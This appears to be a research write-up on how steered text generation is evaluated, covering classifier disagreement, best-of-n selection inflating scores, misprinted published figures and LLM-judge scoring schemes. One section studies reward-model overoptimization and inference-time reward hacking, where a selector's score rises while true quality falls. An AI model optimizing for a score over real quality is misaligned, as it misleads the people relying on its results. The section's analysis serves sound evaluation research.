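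The table shows the overall scores of three systems. The second classifier was T5 for sentiment and BERT for topic.

| Attribute | System | DistilBERT (%) | T5 or BERT (%) | DeBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 |
| Sentiment | Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment | PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Topic | GeDi | 85.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 |
| Topic | Prior CTG | 87.0 | 85.6 | 80.2 |
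| Topic | PPLM | 68.6 | 65.9 | 81.9 |

For sentiment, the classifiers mostly agreed. Among the seven systems built for steering, GeDi was the only one whose three scores differed by more than four points. Its scores differed by almost 17, enough to move it from first place to fourth. (The systems that DeBERTa placed above it include a prompted version of Llama 2.)

For topic, PPLM scored far below GeDi and Prior CTG with two classifiers but slightly above both with DeBERTa. Another system, CAT-PAW, also scored higher with DeBERTa, at 72.6% compared with 55% to 58% with the other two. The topics used for PPLM and CAT-PAW matched only the label Science/Technology, while GeDi, Prior CTG and the prompted models wrote about all four topics and scored lower with DeBERTa. This is probably because DeBERTa applies the Science/Technology label more readily than the other two classifiers. If so, PPLM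 came first because of how topics were mapped to labels, not because it steered better.

The way the classifiers were combined also affected which system came first. Lorandi and Belz compared the average of the three scores with a majority vote on each text. For sentiment, Prior CTG came first by the average, with 92.6%, but GeDi came first by majority vote, with 97.4%. For topic, the same two systems swapped places, although the margins were below two points. The two methods correlated almost perfectly across all systems (0.99 for sentiment and 0.98 for topic), so a high correlation does not guarantee that two methods will rank the same system first.

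Lorandi and Belz chose the average over a majority vote because DeBERTa's labels had the lowest correlation with those of the other two classifiers, which would usually outvote it. Averaging is reasonable if nobody knows which classifier is right, but it removes only the errors that differ between classifiers. All three sentiment classifiers have two labels and so share the floor at 50%. Their close agreement about most systems is therefore weak evidence that human readers would agree with them.

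### New scores beside published ones

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with those in the papers that introduced the systems. The prompts were nominally the same for both scores in each pair. The published score came from one classifier, chosen by the system's developers, and the new score is the average of three classifiers' scores.

| Attribute | System | Published (%) | New (%) |
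|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Prior CTG | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Sentiment | CAT-PAW | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| Sentiment | BOLT | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| Sentiment | PPLM | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Sentiment | DExperts | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| Sentiment | DisCup | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Topic | Prior CTG | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| Topic | CAT-PAW | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

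Two mismatches in the comparison weaken this conclusion. PPLM's published 78.8% comes from the condition that selected the best of several samples, but the new run generated only one per prompt. The matching published figure is 64.4%, so the new score is higher by 18 points rather than three. CAT-PAW's new topic score covers only science-related topics, the kind on which all the systems did best, which may explain part of its rise.

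With eight pairs, one extreme case can also determine the correlation between new and published scores. Excluding DExperts raises it from a weak 0.31 to a fairly strong 0.74.

### Why DExperts fell to chance level

DExperts steers sentiment with two additional language models, an "expert" trained on text with the desired sentiment and an "anti-expert" trained on text with the opposite one. At each step, the program adjusts the logits of the main model as follows:

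new logits = z + α × (z(expert) − z(anti-expert)),

where z stands for the main model's own logits and α for the steering strength. Words that the expert considers likelier than the anti-expert does become more probable.

The appendix to the twelve-system comparison lists the setting α = 0.0, which removes both additional models from the formula and leaves unsteered GPT-2. The score of 50.5% may therefore reflect this setting rather than a failure of the method that the original evaluation hid. *DExperts* (2021), which introduced the method, used α = ±2.0 in a variant with only the anti-expert.

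The prompts make it possible to predict what unsteered GPT-2 would score. *DExperts* started with 100,000 prompts from web pages and had the unsteered model write 25 continuations of each. It defined a prompt as neutral if 12 or 13 of the 25 were positive, and kept 5,000 such prompts. Each continuation of a neutral prompt may have a strong sentiment or none, but positive and negative continuations are about equally common. An unsteered model should therefore score about 50% on these prompts, whether asked for positive or negative text. Lorandi and Belz used the same 5,000 prompts, and DExperts scored 50.5%.

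The other evidence also suggests a fault in the set-up. DExperts scored between 50.3% and 50.5% on all three classifiers over the four sets of prompts. A weak but working method would probably have scored a few points above chance. The new classifiers can't be the main cause, because DisCup ran on the same web prompts and its score fell by only two points.

Multi CTG, a second system in the same comparison, shows a similar pattern. It controls sentiment and topic together. If its texts had no connection to the requests, it would get the sentiment right half the time, the topic a quarter of the time, and both 12.5% of the time. It scored 50.1%, 24.9% and 12.5%. Yet when Lorandi and Belz ran Multi CTG on PPLM's prefixes in 2024, it scored 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic. Different classifiers and prompts might lower the scores, but they are unlikely to bring all three so close to chance.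 The program may not have used the requests, or the researchers may have matched the texts with the wrong requests.

The DExperts result could still reflect a real failure if the appendix lists the default value of α but the run used another. Even then, a mistake in the run would be more likely than a useless method. For example, if the program had steered every text toward positive sentiment, half of the texts would still have matched the requested sentiment. Running DExperts again with a documented, nonzero α would settle the question. Until someone does, its drop from 95.4% to 50.5% should not count as evidence that published scores are inflated.

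### Repeating an evaluation with the original classifier

Researchers reproduce published scores much more closely when they repeat the whole procedure. In 2024, Lorandi and Belz reran Multi CTG and three versions of Prior CTG with the original code and trained models. For each attribute, they generated five texts for each of PPLM's 35 prefixes and scored them with the original developers' classifiers.

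The new sentiment and topic averages were all within two points of the published ones. For the highest-scoring version of Prior CTG, sentiment changed from 99.7% to 99.3% and topic from 97.8% to 98.2%. All 31 pairwise rankings of systems, including those on fluency and diversity, were unchanged. The classifiers were the same as before, so the differences came from rerunning the generation code.

In the rerun, Lorandi and Belz also found that the shared code scored toxicity with a DeBERTa classifier, although the original paper said the scores came from Perspective, an online service run by Google. They tried both and kept DeBERTa because its scores were closer to the published ones. The developers had probably used DeBERTa too, but choosing the closer result also makes a reproduction look more successful. Their choice does not affect the sentiment and topic scores.

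A successful rerun shows that a score is repeatable, but not that people would agree with it. The twelve-system comparison used the same version of Prior CTG and the same 35 prefixes, but its scores were both about eight points lower, at 91.6% for sentiment and 89.7% for topic.

The evidence that the change of classifiers lowered the scores is mixed. Over all four sets of prompts, the three sentiment classifiers, including the developers' own, gave Prior CTG almost identical scores. The two added classifiers probably explain little of the drop in sentiment, and some difference in how the researchers generated the text may explain more. For topic, the scoring rule changed as well. The requested topic now had to score higher than the other three instead of passing a threshold, which is harder for a text that fits two topics.

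### Comparisons without human ratings

The twelve-system comparison used no human ratings, which Lorandi and Belz list as a limitation. It can show where classifiers disagree, but not which classifier agrees most closely with human readers or whether any agrees closely.

This limits what we can conclude from one of its main findings, that systems built for steering consistently outperform prompted general models. On topic, GeDi averaged 84.0%, while the best prompted model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, averaged 55.6%. This 28-point gap is larger than most of the disagreements between classifiers, and GeDi scored higher on all three. But in Yu and colleagues' study, GeDi led by 27 points in the classifier score and by only 0.2 points on the annotators' five-point scale.

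If the same thing happened here, readers would see a much smaller difference between GeDi and Llama 2 than the classifiers measured. Having people label a few hundred of the existing texts from these two systems would show how much of the 28-point gap is real. Both prompted models in the comparison date from 2023, so even a confirmed gap would not apply to current ones.

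## How much does best-of-n sampling raise the scores?

PPLM's best-known results are 51.7% for topic and 73.7% for sentiment. In both tests, a program generated ten texts at a time and kept those that PPLM's attribute model ranked highest. This selection can raise the published percentage by giving the user better text, but readers may credit the steering method with the gain. If the same model selects and scores the texts, the score can also rise faster than the quality of the text.

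### A selector that makes no mistakes

Suppose each output shows the requested attribute with probability p, independently of the others. All n outputs fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so a perfect selector succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each sample independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% with two samples and 89% with ten. Drawing ten samples helps the user a great deal but takes ten times as much compute as drawing one, and the model itself hasn't changed.

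The formula assumes that p is the same for every prefix. If p is 0.4 for half of the prefixes and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.2, but the best of ten succeeds only about 50% of the time, because drawing more samples doesn't help when p is zero.

Keeping k of every n generated texts can multiply the average success rate by at most n/k, because selection adds no new successes. PPLM kept one text in ten in its sentiment tests and three in ten in its topic tests, so the limits are factors of 10 and about 3.3.

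### A selector that makes mistakes

Suppose the selector is a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and p is still 0.2. By the error formula for classifiers, it accepts 26% of the texts. The attribute is present in 69% of the accepted texts (0.18 / 0.26) and about 3% of the rejected ones (0.02 / 0.74).

The program generates ten texts and keeps one that the classifier accepted, choosing at random if there are several. If the classifier rejected all ten, the program keeps any one of them. At least one text is accepted with probability 1 − 0.74^10, or 95%. This is also the score that the classifier would report if it evaluated the texts it had selected. The true success rate is

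0.951 × 0.692 + 0.049 × 0.027 = 0.66.

If a second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would give a score of 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.34, or 63%.

| n | Score from the selector (%) | True success rate (%) | Score from a second classifier (%) | Perfect selector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 70 | 49 | 49 | 59 |
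| 10 | 95 | 66 | 63 | 89 |
| 100 | 100 | 69 | 65 | 100 |

Going from one sample to ten raises the true rate by 46 points but the selector's own score by 69, which overstates the gain by 23 points. The second classifier's score rises by only 37 points, because its errors shrink every difference to 0.8 of its true size. It therefore understates the gain by 9 points, a smaller error than the selector's.

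The true rate levels off at 69%, the share of accepted texts that really show the attribute. Once nearly every batch contains an accepted text, more samples only give the program more accepted texts to choose from, and these are no better on average. In general, the ceiling is

tpr × p / (tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p)).

The level that selection can reach depends heavily on the base rate, p. With the same classifier, it is 32% for p = 0.05 and 90% for p = 0.5. Steering raises p before selection, so it also raises this level.

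The second classifier's score of 63% depends on its mistakes being independent of the selector's. If it also accepted half of the texts that the selector wrongly accepted, its score would be about 74%, which is higher than the true rate. Two classifiers trained on film reviews could easily share that many mistakes.

Real selectors usually rank texts by a score instead of accepting or rejecting them. As n grows, the true rate can then keep rising if the highest scores are the most reliable, or fall if the highest scores go to texts that lack the target topic or sentiment.

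### What selection added to PPLM's human scores

Dathathri and colleagues report these scores from their annotators for the four conditions:

| Attribute | Unsteered, B (%) | Unsteered and selected, BR (%) | Steered, BC (%) | Steered and selected, BCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 11.1 | 15.8 | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| Sentiment | 19.3 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 73.7 |

For topics, best-of-n sampling raised scores by about 5 points, whether or not the model was steered, while steering raised them by about 36.

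For sentiment, selection alone added 22 points and steering alone added 20. Together they added 54, which is 12 more than the sum, as we would expect if steering raises the highest scores that selection can reach. There is no single correct way to divide those 12 points between the two methods, so steering adds 20 points if we compare single samples and 32 if we compare selected ones, but not the full 54.

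Dathathri and colleagues attribute the large effect on sentiment to the high base rate of, for example, negative sentences. This fits the negative half of the test, where selection raised the unsteered score from 34.8% to 54.8%, but not the positive half. Selection raised the positive score from 3.7% to 28.1%, even though that base rate was lower than for any of the seven topics.

A better explanation has to separate how much selection could have achieved from how much it did achieve. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses a measure called recovery:

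recovery = (selected − random) / (perfect − random),

where each term is the average quality of the texts chosen by the selector, at random, or by a perfect selector. A recovery of 0% is no better than choosing at random, and 100% is perfect.

PPLM's published scores are enough for a rough estimate. The perfect scores below come from the binomial distribution, using the base rate of each topic or sentiment and the number of texts kept per batch.

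| Test | Before selection (%) | After selection (%) | Perfect selector (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, unsteered | 11.1 | 15.8 | 34 | 21 |
| Topic, steered | 46.9 | 51.7 | 90 | 11 |
| Sentiment, unsteered | 19.3 | 41.5 | 65 | 49 |
| Sentiment, steered | 39.6 | 73.7 | 99 | 57 |

Low base rates and the milder selection rule explain part of the weak result for unsteered topics, since even a perfect selector would have reached only 34%. They can't explain the result for steered topics, where a perfect selector could have added 43 points and the actual one added 5. The main cause seems to be that PPLM's word lists are poor selectors, while its sentiment classifier is fairly good.

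This is plausible given what the word lists measure. After steering, most samples probably contain several listed words, so the ranking depends on which sample makes such words most probable. This ranking is a weak indicator of whether a reader would find the text on topic.

The recovery figures are approximate. They treat all prefixes for an attribute as equally easy, which makes the perfect scores too high and recovery too low. The base rates also come from few texts. The unsteered texts in condition B reuse the random seeds of the samples chosen for BCR. If seeds that produce good steered texts also tend to produce good unsteered ones, B is slightly too high and the gain from selection slightly too low.

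Selection also made the steered sentiment texts more fluent, raising the annotators' average rating from 2.79 to 3.29. Part of this gain probably comes from the filter that discards repetitive samples.

### Two misplaced decimal points

The appendix of the PPLM paper lists the scores by topic. For steered text without selection, the entries of 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers must be wrong, because the seven steered scores then average 34%, while the published overall score is 46.9%.

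Each of these two scores should be based on 180 verdicts, from 60 texts in three pairings each. No whole number of verdicts out of 180 gives 4.7% or 5.8%. But 84 verdicts are 46.7% and 104 are 57.8%, and dividing these percentages by ten and rounding gives 4.7 and 5.8.

| Topic | B (%) | BR (%) | BC (%) | BCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 4.4 | 5.0 | 18.9 | 27.2 |
| Religion | 5.2 | 7.4 | 56.9 | 54.2 |
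| Politics | 20.0 | 35.6 | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| Science | 24.4 | 28.9 | 49.4 | 61.7 |
| Legal | 6.7 | 11.2 | 28.9 | 40.6 |
| Space | 7.2 | 5.0 | 46.7 (printed as 4.7) | 45.0 |
| Computers | 8.3 | 15.6 | 57.8 (printed as 5.8) | 64.4 |

The corrected scores average 47.2%. The unsteered percentages for religion are more consistent with 135 verdicts than with 180. Giving religion less weight to reflect this lowers the average to 46.8% and reproduces the published totals for the other three conditions.

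The printed numbers also can't be right given the limit on selection. Keeping three texts in ten could raise a score of 5.8% to about 19% at most, but the score for computers after selection is 64.4%. A reader who trusted the table would conclude that selection raised the computers score by 59 points, when it raised it by about 7.

The errors may have affected the paper's conclusions too. Dathathri and colleagues name computers and space as harder topics to control, but with the corrected entries, the hardest topics are the military and law.

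### Selection and the external classifier

If selection only produced texts that fool classifiers, the external classifier's scores should have risen more than the human ones. They rose less:

| Change | Human gain (points) | Classifier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection without steering (B to BR) | 22.2 | 10.0 |
| Selection with steering (BC to BCR) | 34.1 | 14.4 |
| Steering without selection (B to BC) | 20.3 | 12.2 |

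The classifier's scores were 62.2% for BR and 78.8% for BCR. Most of the difference in gains comes from the classifier's floor near 50%, which shrinks every improvement. The simple model that fitted the unselected conditions assumes that the classifier accepts all successes and 41% of failures. It predicts 65% for BR and 84% for BCR. Both actual scores are lower, by amounts that could be chance with 90 texts per condition, but inflation would have made them higher than predicted.

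This is good evidence that the gain from selection was real, because the annotators had no part in choosing the texts. It doesn't show that scores from PPLM's attribute model would have been a fair measure of that gain. That model ranked the samples, so its scores for the selected texts would be high even if its ranking were mostly noise.

### Rivals without selection

In its comparisons with other systems, PPLM applied best-of-n selection only to its own variant, BCR. CTRL generated one text per prefix, weighted decoding and GPT2-FT-RL each generated three, and all of these texts went to the annotators.

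This advantage has an upper limit. Suppose a model competes against itself, with one side submitting the best of n samples and the other a single sample. Each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best, and n of them belong to the first side. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the first side's win rate is at most n/(n + 1), counting ties as half a win. With ten samples, a system could therefore win up to 91% of comparisons against an identical system that submits only one.

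That limit applies when the judge ranks texts exactly as the selector does. It is lower when ties are common. For example, if each text either has the attribute or lacks it, and p is 0.2, a perfect selector with ten samples wins 85% of comparisons.

A fairer comparison would use BC, PPLM's single-sample condition. On sentiment, BC scored 39.6% and CTRL 76.7%, so PPLM's apparent equality with CTRL depends on selection. On the five topics that both systems covered, BC averages 53% with the corrected entry for computers, and CTRL scored 50.0%. Without selection, PPLM still beats weighted decoding, by 46.9% to 35.7% on topic and 39.6% to 18.9% on sentiment. These scores come from separate A/B tests, in which annotators saw different texts side by side, so only the large differences mean much.

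Publishing BCR's scores makes sense because selection is arguably part of PPLM. Its attribute model can rank samples without extra training, and users would receive the selected text. But this is a weak reason to give only PPLM ten attempts, since the same attribute model could also have ranked several outputs from CTRL or weighted decoding.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare selection at different values of n. It is the average logarithm of how many times more probable a text is after selection than before, so it is zero if selection changes nothing.

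For best-of-n sampling, it can be derived from ranks. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary outputs that score below a given text. Without selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n samples has the density n × u^(n − 1), and the average of log u under this density is −1/n. The average logarithm of the density is therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3.

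Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice. That is true of paragraphs sampled at random, but not of a system like CTRL, whose near-greedy sampling almost always picks the most likely words. Such a system would gain little from more samples, because they would hardly differ.

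*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of change. For instance, the KL divergence in the opposite direction is at most n − 1 − log n, or 6.7 for ten samples. This is larger than the bound in the original direction because selection makes low-scoring texts extremely rare.

### When more selection makes the text worse

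In the worked example, the true success rate levels off as n grows. In experiments with learned scoring models, it can also fall.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two texts people prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human readers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. A small model then selected the best of n responses, and the large model scored that response.

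The large model's score first rose and then fell as n increased. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve had the form

R(d) = d × (α − β × d),

where R is the gain over unselected text, and α and β depend on the small model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger selectors and more training data reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the selectors were barely better than chance.

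Two kinds of error produce this curve. Suppose the selector's score equals the true quality plus independent noise. A high score then partly reflects luck, and if both parts follow a normal distribution, the share of any increase in the score that is real equals

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the increase is real. But this kind of noise alone never makes the text worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to texts unlike those in the selector's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a selector may keep choosing longer ones well past the point where length helps.

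*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as occurring when there is a threshold beyond which the true reward is lower than at the threshold, while the selector's score and the KL divergence keep increasing. Combining several selectors reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to the evidence reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

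How far selection can go also depends on how much data trained the selector. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence that selection is allowed to use. Once K passes log M, more samples stop helping unless the selector gets more data. That data has a slowly growing effect. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

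They tested how the peak gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, selectors of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. When the training labels had no noise, the square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest selector, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly.

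None of these experiments involved a requested topic or sentiment, and the two with large reward models treated a model's score as the true score. Compared with the selection in those experiments, choosing the best of PPLM's ten samples is mild. However, the attribute model that ranked BCR's texts had also been used to steer them, so it influenced them more than the selection step's KL divergence of 1.4 suggests.

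Machine translation offers a more direct example of a score rising faster than quality. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) chose among candidate German-to-English translations using COMET-QE, a model that rates a translation without seeing a human one. The chosen translations scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, 38% higher than the 0.347 scored by the best system in a 2019 competition. The outputs selected or optimized in the study's tests were often average or worse on measures that compare a translation with a human one.

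The study had no new human ratings, and the 38% compares the selected translations with a competitor, not with the same system before selection, so some of the increase could be real. But Deutsch and colleagues also found clear errors when they optimized translations for another such measure, Prism-src. One German sentence said that a man was not ill but had a hangover, a "Kater", which can also mean a cat. A translation that said the man had a powerful cat scored better than the correct human one.

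### Choosing among texts for the same prompt

A selector can agree well with people over a whole dataset and still choose badly. Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four responses from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores for the responses, but choosing the highest-rated response to each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain.

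The overall correlation was misleading because 81% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had good responses from every model and others had poor ones, so a judge could get a fairly high correlation by scoring all responses to the first group higher. Best-of-n sampling chooses among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation was only 0.27.

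The same could happen with steered text. A sentiment classifier's scores may match people's ratings partly because continuations of "My dog died" tend to be sadder than continuations of "The pizza". That kind of match doesn't help in choosing among ten continuations of "The pizza".

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt received equal scores 67% of the time. Landesberg gives an example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74.

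Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly. Across 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately bad, which raised recovery under both methods. But both methods used the same pairs, so the improvement is still convincing for choosing between two texts.

The advantage of comparing responses directly may not extend to larger sets. In a smaller test, judges recovered less of the gain by comparing every pair among four responses than by rating each response separately. Recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with ratings for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% and 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is also far from its 21.0% in the main test, so neither figure should be taken as a fixed property of the judge.

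The gain also depends on the judge. In a test of five judges on 500 prompts, the share of the possible gain recovered ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, and it was higher for judges that agreed better with the reference scores within prompts. The closest case to PPLM's is a pilot in which all four responses came from one model. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 2.2% of the possible gain there, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The 2.2% figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts, but samples from one model are probably harder to tell apart than responses from different models.

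### Comparing systems on equal terms

The simplest fair comparison gives every system the same number of samples and the same selector. PPLM's ablation included BR, which applies this selection to the unsteered model. Without BR, readers would not know that selection alone more than doubled the unsteered model's sentiment score.

Using the same n for every system doesn't always make the comparison fair. A system that barely varies its output gains little from ten attempts, so its developers should be allowed to make its sampling more random. Systems with the same n can also use different amounts of compute, since PPLM computes gradients before every token and a prompted model does not. Publishing the score for a single sample beside the best-of-n score lets readers compare systems with or without selection.

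A paper should state n, how many texts the program kept, and what the selector was. Starting from a success rate of 11%, a perfect selector would reach 69% by keeping the best one of ten texts, but 36% by keeping the best three.

Some systems have no fixed n and generate texts until one passes a threshold, a procedure Beirami and colleagues also analyze. In the worked example, it would need 3.8 samples on average and reach the 69% ceiling, so it would beat the best of ten with fewer than half as many samples. It outputs a single text per prefix, but a paper that reported only this would hide the selection. Papers should also report the average number of attempts.

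To show the effect of n, an evaluator doesn't need to generate new texts for every value. Suppose there are N texts for a prefix, sorted from the lowest selector score to the highest. In a random subset of n texts, the text in position i is the highest-scoring one with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the human verdicts by these probabilities gives an estimate of the success rate for every n up to N. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind for their curves. With ten labelled texts per prefix, PPLM's annotators could have provided the whole curve from n = 1 to n = 10.

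The evaluator should be separate from the selector and score the texts after selection. Its error rates should also be measured on the selected texts, because an evaluator that makes some of the same mistakes as the selector will have a higher false positive rate on those texts than on the model's ordinary output.

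## Can a language-model judge replace the classifier or the annotators?

A classifier needs labelled examples of each topic, and human annotators are slow and expensive. Many steering papers from 2025 and 2026 avoid both by using an LLM judge, a large language model that rates or compares texts according to a written prompt. Writing a prompt for a new topic takes a minute, but checking whether the judge's ratings match human ratings takes much longer, and the published checks are small.

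### What the judge rates

Several of these papers take their prompts from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods. Its targets are short concept descriptions, such as "words related to fishing activities and experiences". Most are closer to topics than to sentiments, though one covers negative critiques of art. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and the steering is supposed to bring the concept into the answer even when the instruction has nothing to do with it.

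*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reprints the judge's prompts. The judge rates each answer on three scales, with a separate request for each scale so that one rating can't influence another. The request about the concept leaves out the instruction, and the request about fluency contains only the answer. Each time, the judge writes a short explanation, then a rating in a fixed format.

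| Rating | Concept | Relevance to the instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absent | unrelated | incomprehensible or repetitive |
| 1 | present, but minimal or awkward | minimally or indirectly related | noticeable errors or awkward phrasing |
| 2 | fully and naturally worked in | clearly and directly related | almost perfect |

The wording of these levels can affect the score. The concept prompt includes an instruction to ignore grammar and coherence, but it reserves the top rating for "more natural integration", so the rating still depends partly on writing quality. Yang and colleagues dropped that condition. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives a 2 if the concept is clearly and effectively incorporated. An answer about clothes drawers that suddenly lists fishing tackle might get a 1 under the first wording and a 2 under the second.

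### From three ratings to one score

AxBench combines the ratings for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F) into their harmonic mean,

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

with O = 0 if any rating is 0. The zero rule follows from the formula, because the reciprocal of a rating grows without limit as the rating approaches 0, and this pushes O to 0. Only five totals are possible:

| The three ratings, in any order | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
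|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| any others with a 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

An unsteered answer that is fluent and relevant but never mentions the concept gets 0 for concept and 2 for each of the other two ratings. The ordinary mean would give it 1.33, more than an answer that shows the concept but gets only 1 on all three ratings. The harmonic mean gives it 0. It also gives 0 to an answer that only repeats "fish", however high its concept rating.

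This makes the total sensitive to small disagreements. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) prints two answers to a question about drawers for clothes, both steered toward scientific terms, with ratings from GPT-4o-mini and one person. The first answer came from a model steered by a prompt, and the second from a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

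| Answer | Judge's ratings (C, I, F) | Judge's total | Person's ratings (C, I, F) | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 |

For each answer, the judge and the person differ by one point on one of the three scales. But the judge's totals for the two answers differ by one point, while the person's differ by only 0.3.

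An average total is also hard to convert into a success rate. If a text passes by scoring at least 1 on all three scales, passing texts have totals between 1 and 2, and all others have 0. An average of m therefore means that between m/2 and m of the texts passed. On AxBench, unsteered models averaged 0.15 to 0.17 in the contrastive covariance study, so between 8% and 17% of their texts passed. The study's own method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), averaged 1.01 in the sample that people also rated, so between 51% and 100% passed. A paper can remove this uncertainty by publishing the share of texts that pass, as the same study does for long conversations. There, a reply passes if it scores at least 1 on both concept and fluency, and 93% of CCS replies passed at the start and 80% after 20 turns.

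The total also depends on the order of averaging. Yang and colleagues compute the harmonic mean for each text and then average the results. Jafari and colleagues seem to average each rating over all texts and then take the harmonic mean of the three averages, since this reproduces all twelve of their AxBench totals to within 0.01. Suppose one text is rated 2, 2, 2 and another 0, 2, 2. The first procedure gives (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. In the second, the averages are 1, 2 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.5. The second procedure never gives a lower total than the first, and it hides the failures that the zero rule was meant to penalize. Totals from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

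### Finer scales and fixed labels

For emotions and personality traits, the contrastive covariance study uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which 25 means faint, 50 clearly present and 75 strong. The judge rates the emotion or trait, fluency and relevance in a single request. This is cheaper than separate requests, but a strong impression of the emotion can affect the fluency rating, so many lines of the prompt tell the judge to rate the two independently. The prompt also includes three sample texts with fluency ratings of 15, 55 and 95. The study reports the highest emotion or trait score that a method reaches while fluency and relevance both stay above 85, rather than a mean of the three ratings.

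A finer scale can record that one text is a little angrier than another, but only if the judge uses most of the scale's values, which GPT-5 did not do in Landesberg's test. A steered score also has to be compared with the unsteered model's score. Unsteered models scored between 61 and 68 on the personality traits but 17 to 23 on the emotions, so a steered score of 80 is a large effect for an emotion and a modest one for a trait.

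Jafari and colleagues also multiplied a steering score by a coherence score, each between 0 and 1. The judge's scores in their examples are 0.67 and 0.78, which are consistent with ratings of 7 and 8 on a 1-to-10 scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For one text steered toward anger, the judge gave 0.67 for both steering and coherence, while a person gave 0.75 for steering and 0.60 for coherence. Both products are 0.45, so comparing only the products would show perfect agreement, even though the person rated the text as angrier and less coherent than the judge did.

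In the simplest design, the judge chooses a label, as when GPT-5 sorted stories into positive, neutral and negative. The share of texts with the requested label is then the success rate, but it doesn't show how strongly each text expresses the topic or sentiment. Judges may also be better at choosing labels than at giving graded scores. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of texts about human rights cases, three recent judges matched 96% to 98% of people's labels for whether something occurred, but their graded scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three annotators.

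Part of that weakness comes from disagreement among the annotators, whose Krippendorff's alpha was just 0.09 for comprehensiveness. If the correlations refer to the same ratings, even a judge whose scores exactly matched the average opinion of all such readers would reach a correlation of only about 0.48, because the average of three ratings this inconsistent is mostly noise.

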